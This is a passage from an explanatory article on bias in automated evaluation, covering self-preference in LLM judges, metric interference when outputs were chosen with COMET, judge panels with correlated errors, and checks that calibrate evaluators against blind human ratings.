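In April 2026, Yang and colleagues tested a different change, in which the judge compares two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. It has to pick a winner on each, and the answer that wins most of the five wins overall. The idea is that a familiar style might sway an overall impression but is less likely to decide all five comparisons.

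They tried this on four judges with strong self-preference, and the bias fell by an average of 31.5%. Most of the reduction came from one model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 30.7 points to about 9. The bias of the other three must have fallen by less than a fifth on average. Simply asking the judges to reason first sometimes made the bias slightly worse, although Li and colleagues had found that the same step slightly lowered GPT-4's error bias.

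The judges could still pick the better answer when the difference was large. That check doesn't cover close pairs, where the new format might have made verdicts depend more on the order of the answers. Because the measure counts only answers that win in both orders, less consistent verdicts could lower the measured bias without making the judge fairer. Yang and colleagues also note that the method makes each judgment more expensive.

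Choosing another judge may be simpler. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 picked the clearly better answer at least 80% of the time, and three of those had a self-preference within 8 points of zero. One of the three, DeepSeek V3-0324, had a bias of 2.4 points, but its successor V3.2 had a bias of 22.6 points, so low bias in one version is weak evidence of low bias in the next.

In a study of preference leakage, Li and colleagues compared three judges with human votes on 100 questions. Gemini 1.5 showed the most favouritism toward its own student models and Llama 3.3 showed the least, so Llama would have been the safest choice of the three.

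### Keeping the grader out of the workshop

When developers have used a metric to choose a system's outputs, the usual advice is to grade the system with a different one. This works only if the second metric is unrelated to the first and good enough to rank the systems. Tower-v2, a system in the 2024 WMT competition, is a test case. Its developers had used COMET to choose its translations, and it came first in all 11 language pairs by automatic scores but not by human ratings.

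In their study of metric interference, Pombal and colleagues compared several ways of grading Tower-v2. The table shows how well each agreed with human raters on comparisons between Tower-v2 and other systems, where the maximum is 1. The last column covers only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Score used for grading | All opponents | Strong opponents |
|---|---|---|
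| COMET, which chose the translations | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| COMET after correction | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Switching to another trained metric did not help, presumably because XCOMET and MetricX share many of COMET's errors. The metric least related to COMET, chrF, was by far the worst. It avoids the interference but is too weak a metric for this to help.

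The correction in the last row is called MintAdjust. Pombal and colleagues first collect translations that COMET did not help to choose, and train a model to predict COMET's score for each from the scores of several other metrics. They then replace the COMET scores of all the systems with the model's predictions. If COMET gives a translation 88, but the other metrics give it scores that normally accompany a COMET score of 84, the corrected score will be about 84. This method needs no human ratings, but the user has to know which metric interfered. The other metrics must also be less distorted than COMET, which is uncertain for metrics closely related to it.

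The gain was practically zero over all opponents (0.8278 against 0.8277) and small against strong ones. Another version, which used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems' translations, reached 0.866 over all opponents. That figure is probably too optimistic, because this version was the best of 18 on the same data. A simple average of the same metrics, calculated for each translation and then for each system, reached 0.846 without any such model, so much of the benefit may come from combining metrics.

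Developers can also combine metrics earlier, when they choose the outputs. Kovacs and colleagues had each metric rank 128 candidate translations and kept the candidate with the best average rank. Their best combination included MetricX, COMET-22, BLEURT and chrF. Human raters found significantly fewer errors in its choices than in greedy translations, and the combination came first in five of six language pairs. Selecting with a single metric had generally brought no improvement. In the example of the online seller, the translation chosen by the combination did not claim that the item was out of stock and received 2 penalty points, compared with 11 for MetricX's choice.

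The benefit varied with the kind of text. In the two language pairs with results broken down by text type, the combination had slightly more errors than greedy decoding on news (2.16 points against 1.95 for English to German, and 3.90 against 3.56 for Chinese to English), though these samples are small.

Scoring 128 candidates against one another takes over 16,000 comparisons per passage for each reference-based metric. A faster version first uses reference-free metrics to narrow the candidates to 32, which leaves about 1,000 comparisons. In English to German, raters found fewer errors in its choices than in greedy translations of news, reviews and speech. In Chinese to English, its choices were better than greedy translations for reviews but worse for news and manuals.

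Once a system has used most of the common metrics to choose its outputs, hardly any are left for grading it independently. Kovacs and colleagues therefore recommend human evaluation for such systems where possible.

### When does a panel of judges help?

A panel's bias toward a system is the average of its judges' biases. If four judges come from four model families and each adds 6 points to its own family's answers, every family gains 1.5 points from the panel, so comparisons among the four are fair. A system from a fifth developer gains nothing, which puts it at a 1.5-point disadvantage. If two of the four judges come from one family, that family gains 3 points.

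Awuni and colleagues measured family preferences of 3.4 to 8.4 points. A panel that weights their four judges equally would reduce these to between 0.9 and 2.1 points, so the largest unfair advantage of one family over another would be about 1.2 points. When comparing two systems, a panel with no judge from either system's family would be better still.

Changing the judges on a panel can change many of its verdicts. When Awuni and colleagues used panels in which one judge shared a family with a candidate, 18.5% of verdicts differed from those of the balanced panel. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of verdicts. Not all of these changes come from favouritism, because any change of judges also changes the random errors. Using only Gemma judges changed 58.3% of verdicts, but mainly because Gemma tended to choose whichever answer came first.

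Averaging works less well when judges make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges on 1,000 items with known answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. A panel that cost nine times as much as one judge therefore provided the information of about two. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these mistakes, the judges had wrongly chosen the label "contradiction", so even a unanimous panel can have a consistent bias.

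Adding judges doesn't reduce a bias that they all share. Judges can share a bias because they have a common base model, the same preference data, or training text from the same language model. A shared bias may be why AutoRank overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT despite combining five evaluators, since most of the five were related to the system's training signals.

Evaluators from different developers aren't necessarily independent. The five models in Żatuchin's analysis all favoured machine-written product descriptions, so a panel of them might compare chatbots fairly but still underrate human writers.

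### The smallest adequate check

Before relying on an evaluator, users should check whether it and the systems being compared share base models, developers, training text, or metrics used to choose outputs. If one system is more closely connected to the evaluator than its rivals are, an evaluator without that connection is preferable.

A judge that compares pairs should see each pair in both orders. According to Awuni and colleagues, a judge that has a stable preference and makes only random mistakes can't reverse its verdict in more than half of the pairs. Gemma reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, which suggests it followed the order of the answers. This test needs no human ratings, so it can rule out a judge before anyone pays for ratings.

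It is essential to have people rate every system's output on a random set of inputs, without seeing the systems' names. Researchers then convert the evaluator's scores to the same scale and subtract the human rating from each. Suppose that, on 200 inputs, the evaluator overrates system A by an average of 0.30 points and system B by 0.05, so it favours A by 0.25. If the differences between the evaluator's scores and the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 within each system and vary independently, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(2/200), or about 0.20, so the bias is probably real.

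If the evaluator had put A ahead by 0.20 points, the correction would leave B ahead by 0.05, with the same margin of 0.20, which is too wide to tell which system is better. Reducing the margin to 0.10 would take about 770 inputs. For this decision, it doesn't matter whether the distortion comes from favouritism, a bias against B's style or a generally weak evaluator. If the evaluator fails the check, the same ratings can still be used in the control-variate estimator.

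The check needs repeating when the evaluator changes version or a new kind of system is added to the comparison. If human ratings are unavailable, a second evaluator built from a different pretrained model can at least show whether the ranking depends on the choice of evaluator. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than human ratings, since both may have the same bias.
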